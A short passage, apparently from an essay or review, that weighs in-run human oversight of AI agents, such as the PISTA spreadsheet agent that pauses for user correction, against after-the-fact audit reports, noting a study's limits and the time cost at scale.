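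Sabouri and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent requires people to take part during the run, not to review it better afterward. They built PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that pauses after it changes data or formulas or makes a choice that affects later steps, so the user can question or correct each step before it continues. They report that users in a 16-person study caught errors that a later review would have missed. But they compared PISTA with an ordinary agent, not with one whose finished runs came with an audit report, so the study does not show that taking part works better than a good audit.

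Taking part also uses up the time that people hoped to save by using an agent. Eight of the 12 participants in the first Microsoft study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. Pausing may be worthwhile for a tax return, but an operator with thousands of runs a week could pause only a few. For the rest, the operator still has to choose between a report that people will read and one that lets them check the auditor's work.
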